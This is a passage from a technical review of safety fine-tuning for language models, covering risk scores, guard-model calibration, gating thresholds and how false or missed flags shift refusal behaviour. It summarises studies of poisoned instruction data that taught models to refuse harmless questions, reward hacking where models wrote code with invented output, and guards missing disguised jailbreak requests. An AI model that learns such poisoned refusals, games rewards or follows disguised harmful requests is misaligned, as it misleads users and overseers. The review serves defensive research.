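harmful rate = number of harmful answers / 64

The dataset labels all 5,000 prompts harmful, yet 2,607 of them never drew a harmful answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 64 attempts each. Only five drew one every time. Even 64 attempts can miss a weakness, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has about an even chance of drawing none. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, with 320,000 answers and 960,000 guard-model verdicts for one model, and another model needs its own scores.

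Gupta and colleagues use the harmful rate to select training data. They discard prompts that never or always succeed, rank the rest, and fine-tune the model on the hardest half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own harmless answers. For comparison, they also train on a random half, and they repeat both runs with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The results for the 8-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak's test prompts were:

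| Training prompts | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% |

When harmless prompts were included, choosing the hardest half reduced harmful answers by 2.8 percentage points compared with choosing a random half, but increased refusals of harmless prompts by 19 points. Selecting prompts by score therefore favoured safety over helpfulness, without clearly improving the trade-off between them.

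The harmful rate would be a poor way to choose between a safety reward and a helpfulness reward, because it shows where the model needs more practice rather than whether it should refuse. More than half of the harmful prompts would score 0, so the model would earn the helpfulness reward on them.

The damage that training on an example would do is harder to predict from its text. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model less safe, and toxicity filters may not catch the examples responsible. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, SQSD, based on how each example would change the model's weights.

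They first fine-tune a copy of the model on unsafe examples. The difference between its weights before and after gives a "danger" direction. A second copy, trained to prefer safer answers, gives a "safety" direction. For each candidate example z, they then compute the change that one training step on it would make, and compare that change with both directions:

SQSD(z) = Σ_m (u_m · d_m − u_m · s_m)

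Here, u_m is the change to the weight matrix m, and d_m and s_m are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length 1. Each product is positive when the change points along the direction and negative when it points the other way. If a change has a product of 0.03 with the danger direction and −0.01 with the safety direction, it adds 0.04 to the score. The score applies to the whole training example because the calculation includes the response that the model would learn to imitate. The same prompt could score differently with a different response.

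To test the score, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked examples from Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, and fine-tuned separate models on five groups of 1,000. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on Dolly, the attack success rate was 71.3% with the highest-scoring group and 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% with the next four. The rate fell with each lower-scoring group in 10 of 12 settings. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so scoring with the smaller model could save computation.

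Examples that look harmless can therefore be risky to train on, though their text does contain clues. A ready-made reward model that scored only the safety of each prompt and response separated the highest and lowest groups by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. The reward model ranked the groups in between much less reliably. SQSD's results depend on which saved version of the model supplies the weight changes. In three of the 12 settings, the team did not use its first choice because, it says, that choice failed to predict the damage consistently. The reported results may therefore somewhat overstate SQSD's success.

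This third quantity matters for Goel and colleagues' aim of keeping a safe model safe during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on school mathematics problems, its attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 29.0%, and their gated method reduced it only to 19.0%. On Llama 3.1, the rate was 2.7% with the method and 12.3% without it. A probe that has learned to treat mathematics as harmless will give these examples low scores and leave the KL penalty near its minimum, even when they are weakening the model's refusals. A score like SQSD is better suited to this use, while the harm in the request is the relevant quantity for teaching a model which requests to refuse.

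### Reducing a score to yes or no

Even a good score loses information when a developer turns it into a binary label. For example, most people who ask "How do I open a pin-tumbler lock without the key?" are probably locked out or curious, but a burglar could use the same answer. If four out of ten annotators would refuse the question, a majority vote labels it harmless, just like a question about an equation. A stricter rule that flags any prompt with at least three votes for refusal gives it the same label as the bank-password request.

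A sensible response might explain how such locks work and suggest calling a locksmith, but neither label describes that response. If the prompt is labelled harmless, a helpfulness reward may favour the most detailed instructions, while a reward for refusing prompts labelled harmful discourages any explanation. OpenAI's rule-based rewards allow for some variety by using three response types, but each prompt still has to fit one of them.

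A soft gate could keep the annotators' 0.4, but a single number still combines severity with uncertainty. A judge might give lock-picking instructions a 3 out of 5 because they could do moderate harm, which Goel and colleagues' formula converts to 0.5. A probe might also give the lock question 0.5 because it cannot clearly classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. The gate would apply the same safety weight to both, although only the probe's score reflects uncertainty. The harmful rate counts harmful answers regardless of severity, a limitation Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. If half of the model's answers to the lock question were judged harmful, the score would be 0.5 whether they contained a vague hint or a complete burglary plan.

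## How far can the risk scores be trusted?

A scorer ranks well if it gives harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones. It is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the prompts scored 0.8 are harmful. A scorer can have either quality without the other. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves the prompts in the same order. It would not change the AUROC or Spearman correlation that Goel and colleagues report for their probe, so those figures can't show whether a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that the prompt is harmful. Conversely, if half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, a scorer that gives every prompt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

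### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups prompts with similar scores into bins, compares the average score in each bin with the share of prompts that are harmful, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |average score in bin b − harmful share of bin b|

Here n_b is the number of prompts in bin b and N is the total number.

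Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to 100 prompts, of which 60 are harmful, and 0.05 to another 100, of which 5 are harmful. The gap between the score and the harmful fraction is 0.35 for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is ½ · 0.35 + ½ · 0 = 0.175. Changing every 0.95 to 0.60 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.81, because the order of the prompts would stay the same.

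Studies of guard models usually compute a slightly different version of ECE, which compares the model's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. A score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence that the prompt is safe. In the example, all 200 verdicts have 95% confidence and 155 of them (77.5%) are correct, so the ECE is again 17.5%.

The two versions of ECE can give different results. If the scores were 0.775 and 0.225, confidence would equal accuracy and the second ECE would be zero. But 60% of the prompts scored 0.775 and 5% of those scored 0.225 would be harmful, so both risk scores would be 17.5 percentage points too high. A soft gate uses the risk score itself, so a low published ECE is only partly reassuring.

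### The first study of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic study of guard models' calibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Six of the models can classify prompts, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, the nine models' average ECE ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Most of the miscalibration they describe is overconfidence. On one mixed set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

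Liu and colleagues also used 602 examples from HarmBench in which attackers had disguised the requests. All six models were worse calibrated on these prompts, with an ECE of 34.9% to 69.3%, than on the responses, with 12.1% to 30.8%. Even WildGuard, the best calibrated on the prompts, had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

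However, every prompt in this set is harmful, and only the responses include both safe and unsafe examples. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes the set as pairs of a harmful request and a model's response, and *HarmBench* (2024) reports that the responses came from attacks on a range of models. The correct score for a prompt is therefore always 1, and ECE measures roughly how far the scores fall below that. A prompt scored 0.7 contributes about 0.3, and a missed prompt scored 0.1 contributes about 0.9. A scorer that always returned 1 would look perfect, as it would in Goel and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

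Because there were no harmless prompts to flag by mistake, WildGuard's F1 of 92.8% means that it caught about 87% of the prompts. Even if it had been completely certain that the 13% it missed were harmless, overconfidence could account for only 13 points of its ECE. If the F1 and ECE use the same labels, the other 22 points must come from harmful prompts that WildGuard caught with too little confidence. This is still a concern for a soft gate, which would give those prompts too little safety weight. But it provides no evidence about false flags, and the comparison with responses is uneven because some of the responses were harmless.

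### Attempts to correct the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. This doesn't change how the prompts rank or which ones are flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, which helped little. The first Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Choosing T on 100 examples from the training half of WildGuardMix, a mixed safety dataset, worked better. It lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4% using the T from XSTest.

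In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found larger gains with six general-purpose language models that judged whether content was harmful. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the test items cut ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so these gains are close to the best case. A developer who wants calibrated scores should label a sample of the prompts the gate will receive, rather than rely on a temperature fitted on a public benchmark.

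Contextual calibration corrects a guard model's scores without labelled data. It measures the guard's score on an empty input, such as a single space, and adjusts all other scores for that bias. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 and turns a score of 0.02 into 0.80. On a HarmBench set of 239 harmful prompts, this cut WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. Because the correction raises every score, testing it only on harmful prompts would have hidden this failure.

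Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the average score of a whole dataset. It raised the average prompt ECE of all six models, probably because it treats a high proportion of harmful prompts as bias.

Retraining the guard may help more. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to give the same verdict when a text is reworded. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses, but the error remained above 20%.

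### Results from 2026

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of 13 guard models on seven datasets that they had not used to train their own model. That model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. It scores a text by comparing how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 came second at 9.51%. A small Granite Guardian model had the highest average, at 25.77%, largely because its ECE was 65.4% on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

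Here again, good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best on average at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones, but its ECE was 13.84%. Which guard is better calibrated also depends on the dataset. Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard on OpenAI's moderation set (7.1% against 16.0%) but a much higher one on BeaverTails (26.6% against 14.2%).

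Hu had no guard of his own in the comparison. He tested four guards and the six general-purpose models on the same items from public benchmarks, with about as many harmful items as harmless ones. The averages were:

| Scorer | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
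| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on one benchmark that overlapped with their training data. On average, the guards flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models, but two guards missed a third or more of the harmful ones. A model with a low ECE can also miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items.

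General-purpose judges can also be sensitive to the format of the question. Hu asked each model to answer A for "flag" or B for "do not flag". When he swapped the letters, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from flagging 97% of the safe XSTest questions to flagging 33%. A developer who uses such a model as a risk scorer would need to test the instructions along with the model.

Llama Guard 3 appears in all three studies, with an average ECE of 9.5%, 15.5%, 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. These differences come from both the test data and the methods, so no single figure describes a guard's calibration in general. The lower figures in Lek and colleagues' study therefore do not show that calibration has improved since 2024.

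Predicting when a guard will be wrong is also hard. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct. On 13 new datasets, the best estimates still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%.

### Other languages and professional subjects

Hu's items are all in English, and he gives no separate results for dialects. Tests in other languages mostly measure how often guards misclassify prompts, not how well their risk scores are calibrated. *BabelSafe* (2026), for example, compares 11 guards by recall, F1 and the share of harmless prompts they flag.

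*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, tests guards on 72,229 items in six languages. On one measure, the developers' own guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while three others flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. These figures combine English with the other languages, so they don't isolate the effect of language.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tests guards that check the actions of AI agents, using the same requests in different languages. One Nemotron guard with 30 billion parameters flagged a larger share of harmless steps when the request wasn't in English. The increase was 4.7 percentage points for German and 5.0 for Amharic. No guard with at least 12 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks after translation. If guards that score training prompts behave similarly, a gate would apply the safety loss more often to harmless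 prompts in Amharic than to the same prompts in English.

Risk scores are also less reliable on professional subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guards on legal material based on the rules of state bar associations, and finds that false-flag rates differ widely between guards. A developer who fine-tunes a model for lawyers might learn little from a general benchmark about how often a gate wrongly flags legal prompts.

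### Why scores change with the data

One reason is that guards follow different policies. ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, which explains why it missed most of the harmful BeaverTails items in Hu's test. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter version flagged 6% of English prompts that asked for misinformation and none of those in Igbo. The low rate in English suggests that language was a smaller problem than policy. Recalibration can't fix this, because changing the scale can't separate a request for misinformation from a request for a recipe if the guard gives both the same low score.

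Alarming words cause the opposite error, making guards flag harmless prompts. Lek and colleagues found that on PHTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard flagged 23% of harmless prompts and the small Granite Guardian flagged 72%. They also tested harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text. A Granite model flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word (2 prompts) and 10.6% of those with three (12 prompts). These counts are small, but the pattern fits a scorer that adds up suspicious words. When Liu and colleagues gave the first Llama Guard only the word "unsafe" as a prompt, its probability of "safe" was 18.2%, compared with 75.5% for a blank space.

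Missing context is harder to measure. A request to write an email asking employees for their passwords may come from a security team running a drill. If the authorisation is in the system prompt or an earlier message, a scorer that reads only the latest message will miss it. Even a scorer that reads the whole text may use it poorly. Lek and colleagues placed a harmful phrase at different points in harmless text of increasing length, and the F1 scores of several guards fell sharply when the phrase came early.

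Scores based on responses can shift even when the prompts stay the same. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, although each group contained only a few dozen responses. A similar problem arises when a judge rates responses during training, because the model's style of answering changes as it learns.

### Choosing a threshold

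A hard gate needs a threshold, and 0.5 has no special claim to be the right one. A common method starts with the share of false flags that the developer will tolerate, called α here. The developer scores a held-out set of harmless prompts and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than that share:

τ = the lowest threshold for which the share of harmless prompts with r(x) ≥ τ is at most α

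Lowering the threshold never catches fewer harmful prompts, so the best choice for catching them is the lowest threshold that keeps the share of harmless prompts flagged within the limit α. With 10,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, the gate may flag 100 of them, so the developer sets the threshold just above the 101st-highest score. The developer then measures recall on a separate set of harmful prompts. If recall is too low, the developer can either accept more false flags or find a better scorer.

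The statistical basis is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lek and colleagues cite for their guard. The lemma uses the ratio of a text's probability if it is harmful to its probability if it is harmless. A threshold on this ratio catches at least as many harmful prompts as any other test with the same false-flag rate. Any score that ranks prompts in the same order works equally well, even if it is not calibrated. Real guards only approximate the true ratio, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

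The tolerated false-positive rate, α, has to suit the share of harmful prompts in the training mix. Suppose the mix contains 95,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, and the gate flags 80% of the harmful ones. With α = 1%, it also flags 950 harmless prompts, so 19% of the 4,950 flagged prompts are harmless. With α = 5%, it flags 4,750 harmless prompts, which is nearly half of all flagged prompts even if the gate flags every harmful one.

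Hu uses a formula that also takes the cost of each error into account:

cost = (1 − π) · false-flag rate + π · λ_miss · miss rate

When 5% of prompts are harmful (π = 0.05) and missed and false flags count equally (λ_miss = 1), OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the six general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a missed flag counts ten times as much (λ_miss = 10), its weighted error is 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A developer should therefore decide how bad each error would be for the trained model before choosing a scorer.

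The harmless validation prompts must also resemble the data the gate will run on, and there must be enough of them. On XSTest, for example, a 1% limit on false flags allows only two.

Some guards give almost only extreme scores, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of scores were at zero or one for a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When he limited false flags to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of harmless examples have the maximum score, no threshold can exclude them without also excluding the harmful examples with that score. Na's own guard, which gives a score without written reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

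Training prompts don't have to be scored immediately, so a developer can also send uncertain ones to human reviewers before training starts. In Hu's test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made errors on 13.6% of all items, but on only 7.3% of the items left after Hu set aside the fifth it was least confident about.

### What hard and soft gates need

For a hard gate, only the order of the scores and the position of the threshold matter. In the example with 200 prompts, correcting the score of 0.95 to 0.60 changes nothing if the threshold is 0.5, because the gate flags the same 100 prompts. If the threshold is 0.7, the gate no longer flags any prompts after the correction, so the developer has to choose a new threshold after any recalibration.

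A soft gate with g(x) = r(x) uses each risk score as a weight. Before the correction, the weights in the example add up to 100, but only 65 prompts are harmful. Afterwards they add up to 65. Calibrated scores always add up to the number of harmful prompts, because each score is the probability that its prompt is harmful. Reducing the overall safety weight λ can lower the total without recalibration, but it also shrinks the weights from low scores, which were already correct.

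The soft gate also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. If a scorer is calibrated on a balanced test set, 90% of the prompts it scores 0.9 are harmful. In a training mix with 5% harmful prompts of the same kinds, the odds that a prompt with that score is harmful are 19 times lower. Only about 32% of those prompts are harmful, so a weight of 0.9 is nearly three times too high. A hard gate with a fixed threshold would flag the same share of harmless prompts in both sets, but a larger share of its flags would be false in the training mix.

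Overconfident scores remove much of the difference between soft and hard gates. When nearly all scores are zero or one, as in Na's reasoning guard, a soft gate assigns almost the same weights as a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5. Either gate would give a wrongly flagged mosquito question the full safety weight.

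## What does a wrongly set gate do to the model in training?

A wrongly set gate either applies the safety loss to a harmless prompt or fails to apply it to a harmful one. A single error hardly changes the model. The effect of many errors depends first on how common harmful prompts are in the training mix.

### Adding up the errors

With a hard gate, every flagged prompt contributes the gradient of its safety loss, and every other prompt contributes nothing. Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, t the catch rate (the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags) and f the false-flag rate. Averaged over the mix, the safety gradient is

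λ · [π · t · G_caught + (1 − π) · f · G_false]

G_caught is the average gradient of the safety loss on harmful prompts the gate flags, and G_false is the average gradient on harmless prompts it flags. For a soft gate, t and f become the average weights on harmful and harmless prompts, and G_caught and G_false become weighted averages.

Suppose a gate with t = 90% and f = 3% runs on 10,000 prompts:

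| | 2% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 180 of 200 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 294 of 9,800 | 150 of 5,000 |
| Harmless share of flagged prompts | 62% | 3% |

The scorer performs equally well in both columns. On ordinary traffic (first column), harmful requests are rare, so most of the prompts that receive the safety loss would be harmless. On a curated set with equal halves, the same error rates would make only a small share of them harmless. To get the harmless share down to 10% on ordinary traffic, the gate could make only 20 false flags, a rate of 0.2%. Adding 5,000 known harmful prompts would also lower the share, to about 6%, but the safety loss would still apply to the 294 falsely flagged prompts.

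These figures count prompts, but some prompts affect the model more than others. If the safety loss is the negative log-probability of a refusal, its slope with respect to the refusal's log-odds has size 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of refusing. For a model that refuses the bank-password request 95% of the time, that prompt's slope has size 0.05. A falsely flagged equation that the model would refuse 0.1% of the time has a slope of size 0.999. At those values, the 150 false flags in the curated set account for 40% of the total slope size across flagged prompts. For a model with no safety training, their share would start much closer to the 3% in the table.

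### What a false flag teaches

A supervised loss with a refusal as its target teaches the model to refuse the flagged prompt. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) comes closest to testing this, although it is about sabotaging training data. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it could not answer harmless instructions. They then replaced the real answers with these excuses in a random 1% to 10% of 52,000 training examples and fine-tuned OPT, an older family of open models, on the data.

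The models then refused harmless questions from a different dataset, such as how airplanes fly and which American state is largest. Their writing stayed fluent. With 10% of the answers replaced, a score for how well responses fit their instructions fell only from 0.68 to 0.65 on the largest model, so a developer who checked only text quality could miss the damage. The experiment shows that misplaced refusals spread to new questions. It can't be used to set a limit on a safety gate's false flags, because the data had no such gate and most of the excuses were about missing information rather than danger.

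The number may be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training data was often sufficient to get a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. In the mix above with 2% harmful prompts, flagged prompts make up 4.7% of the data, and most of them are harmless.

The wording of the refusal may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) hypothesizes that a stock refusal opening, repeated over many harmful prompts, becomes tied to their surface vocabulary. If so, training on a falsely flagged question about killing a mosquito would strengthen the link between "kill" and an apology. But *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) trained four models with losses that use no refusal examples, and over-refusal still rose as safety improved.

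A wrongly set gate has a different effect when it controls a KL penalty. In the method of Goel and colleagues, raising an equation's risk score from 0 to 1 raises the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the task weight from 0.9 to 0.1, which makes the penalty 81 times as heavy relative to the task loss. The model then learns little from the equation, but it doesn't begin to refuse it unless the reference model already did.

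With a reward for harmless content, a wrongly set gate does even less damage, at least in theory. Under the TARS safety reward, a correct list of cleaning products that one must never mix, a refusal and an empty response can all earn 1, so the useful answer is neither penalized nor encouraged. When the rewards tie, GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt, and the model only misses a chance to learn to be helpful.

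That tolerance depends on the harm scorer giving the useful answers a score below 0.1. TARS gives the full reward of 1 below that threshold and otherwise subtracts the score from 1. If two such lists have a harm score of 0.12 and two refusals have 0.01, the lists earn 0.88 and the refusals earn 1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the reward had been for refusing.

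### Why wavering prompts are the vulnerable ones

Suppose the gate falsely flags "How do I kill a Python process?" and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering. If the model writes two refusals and two answers, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each answer gets −1, so training makes refusing more likely. If all four responses answer the question, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the false flag has no effect.

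A false flag can thus do harm only if the group contains both kinds of response. The chance of that depends on how often the model already refuses the prompt:

| Refusal rate on the prompt | Chance of a mixed group of four |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 87.5% |

If all 294 false flags from the earlier example fell on equations that the model refuses once in a thousand times, about one group would be mixed, compared with about 257 if they fell on questions that the model refuses half the time. Repetition makes this worse, because each mixed group raises the refusal rate and so makes the next mixed group more likely, until refusals dominate.

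With supervised refusal targets, by contrast, the training data contains the refusal even if the model would never have generated it, and training pushes hardest toward refusal on the prompts the model was most likely to answer.

### Clustered errors

Real scorers make their mistakes in clusters, often around alarming words that also make a model less likely to answer. If false flags were scattered at random instead, correct labels on similar prompts would mostly outweigh them. With 3% of harmless prompts flagged, the model would still be rewarded for answering 97% of questions like the one about mosquitoes.

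Suppose 420 of the 9,800 harmless prompts contain a violent verb, and all 294 false flags fall among them. The overall false-flag rate is still 3%, but the gate flags 70% of the harmless prompts with violent verbs. If training rewards refusing flagged prompts as strongly as answering unflagged ones, the net effect is to push the model towards refusing prompts like these. The same happens with any group of similar prompts when the gate flags more than half of them, however low its average error rate.

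Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, derive the same point for reward models. If ρ(x) is the probability that the label on input x is wrong, the expected loss on it is

(1 − ρ(x)) · loss against the true label + ρ(x) · loss against a wrong label

Where ρ(x) is high, the wrong label dominates the gradient.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A model can learn to trigger or avoid only the systematic kind. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added both kinds of error to the reward for an arithmetic task, with four responses to each prompt. Moderate random errors delayed training but made little difference to final accuracy. Systematically rejecting some correct answers had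 a similar effect.

Rewarding wrong answers systematically was far more damaging. When any response containing the word "python" earned full reward, the models learned to write code with invented output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy only levelled off too low, because responses with that word mostly contained sound reasoning. Error rates at the start of training did not predict the result. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced worse models than accepting them on both sides, although it let fewer wrong answers through at first.

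A gate's errors fit neither pattern exactly. The prompt determines them, so the model can't trigger or avoid them by changing its response. But each random error in this experiment affected a single response, whereas a false flag changes the ranking of the whole group of responses. If false flags cluster on certain kinds of prompts, the model can learn to recognize those prompts and refuse them, so the reassuring result on random errors may not apply to a gate.

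### Missed flags

The gate misses a share π · (1 − t) of all prompts, which is 20 prompts in the 2% mix and 500 in the balanced one. What the model learns from the missed prompts depends on what training signal remains when the safety loss is off.

In supervised training, the effect of a wrongly set gate depends on the response in the data. If the data already pairs the harmful prompt with a refusal, the ordinary loss still teaches that refusal, but with less weight. Under the loss routing of López-Ávila and colleagues, a missed prompt gets a KL penalty, which holds the model to its earlier behavior. The dangerous case is customer data with a harmful answer attached, because the ordinary loss then teaches the model to reproduce that answer.

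A few harmful examples trained on without the safety term are enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. When Goel and colleagues trained five models on general instructions mixed with 1% harmful examples and used no safety term, the attack success rate reached 70% to 93%. Their gated method kept it between 3% and 5%, and a fixed KL penalty kept it at about 7%. If 10% of the training mix were harmful and a gate caught 90% of those examples, the missed ones would also make up 1% of the mix, though the examples it caught would presumably offset some of the damage.

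They also come close to testing a gate that misses every harmful example. In a comparison of fixed weights on purely harmful data, one setting weighted the task loss at 0.9 and the KL penalty at 0.1, as their gate would if every risk score were 0. The attack success rate exceeded 89% on both models tested. With the weights reversed, as if every score were 1, it stayed below 10% on both. These results don't show what would happen with a gate that misses, say, a tenth of harmful examples.

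In reinforcement learning, if the gate fails to flag a risky prompt, the helpfulness reward scores the responses. Suppose the gate misses the bank-password request, and the model writes three refusals that score 0.2 each and one finished message that scores 0.9. The message gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write the message. Some rewards for prompts treated as harmless, such as AlphaAlign's, also penalise refusal directly.

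As with false flags, a model that responds the same way every time has some protection. If it refuses in all four responses, training has no compliance to reinforce. This protection is probably weakest for disguised requests, because role-play that hides a request from the scorer may also bring the model close to complying.

### A bound for imperfect scores

Goel and colleagues prove a limit on how much bad scores can cost. Let r be a prompt's true risk, s its estimated risk, and β(s) the safety weight that the gate assigns. Let q(β, r) be the value of using weight β on an example with risk r, counting both safety and usefulness. Then

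|average of q(β(s), r) − average of q(β(r), r)| ≤ L_q · L_β · average of |s − r|

The constant L_β limits how fast the weight can change as the score changes, and L_q limits how fast the value can change as the weight changes. The proof combines these limits to show that a score that is off by |s − r| changes the weight by at most L_β · |s − r| and the value by at most L_q · L_β · |s − r|.

The team's own gate has L_β = 0.8, because its weight rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9. If the scores are off by 0.1 on average, the bound is 0.08 · L_q. Nobody has estimated L_q, so the bound can't be converted into a number of refusals or harmful answers. The scores correlate with human ratings, which the team takes as a sign that the average error is small, but the correlation only compares rankings, so the scores could still be far off.

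The theorem does not cover hard gates. Moving a score from 0.499 to 0.501 can change a hard gate's weight from 0 to 1, so no finite L_β exists. Like the team's theorem in favour of adaptive weights, the bound adds up results example by example, so it ignores any effect that errors on mosquito questions have on other questions. The team says the theory does not describe the full course of training. The theory also does not guarantee that a gate with imperfect scores beats a constant weight, since the harm from the errors could exceed the gain from adapting.

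### Experiments with corrupted labels

None of these experiments flips a known share of a gate's labels and compares the result with a correctly gated run. That comparison is essential because training on correctly labeled prompts can also make a model refuse harmless ones. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only on disguised harmful prompts, its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%.

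Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, deliberately corrupted safety labels, though in the training data of reward models rather than in a gate. The data has about 102,000 pairs of responses, each labelled with the preferred one. Trained on the clean labels, models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 92.3 and 94.9 on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The team then ranked the pairs using internal features of the reward model that track safety, and reversed the labels of those that most strongly favoured the safe response. Reversing a small fraction lowered the safety score substantially but hardly changed the score for ordinary chat. Such damage would not show up in an average error rate or a test of general quality.

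Labels can also be unsuitable for a purpose even if nobody has corrupted them. Pan and colleagues used a program that looks for suspicious labels and estimated that only 1.4% were wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used set of paired responses. Yet *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe in 43,452 pairs from that dataset. Both findings can be true because the label marks the safer of two responses, and both responses may be harmful. A developer who used the preferred responses as targets for a safety loss would train the model to give harmful answers to prompts that the gate had flagged correctly.

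Something similar may explain a result in *DataRx* (2026), which mixed safety data into fine-tuning on school mathematics. Adding a small number of safe examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the attack success rate. When the supposedly safe examples came from BeaverTails, increasing their share made the models less safe. *DataRx* attributes this to noisy or low-quality samples.

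## Why do models still refuse harmless prompts when the safety loss skips them?

A gate selects which examples produce a safety gradient, but that gradient changes weights the model uses for every prompt. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt can therefore make it refuse a harmless one too, even when the gate has labelled both correctly.

A single training step is enough to see this. Let z(x) be the log-odds that the model refuses prompt x, and p(x) the matching probability. If the safety loss is −log p(x), a step of size η on a harmful prompt x changes the log-odds on a harmless prompt x′ by about

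Δz(x′) = η · λ · (1 − p(x)) · [∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)]

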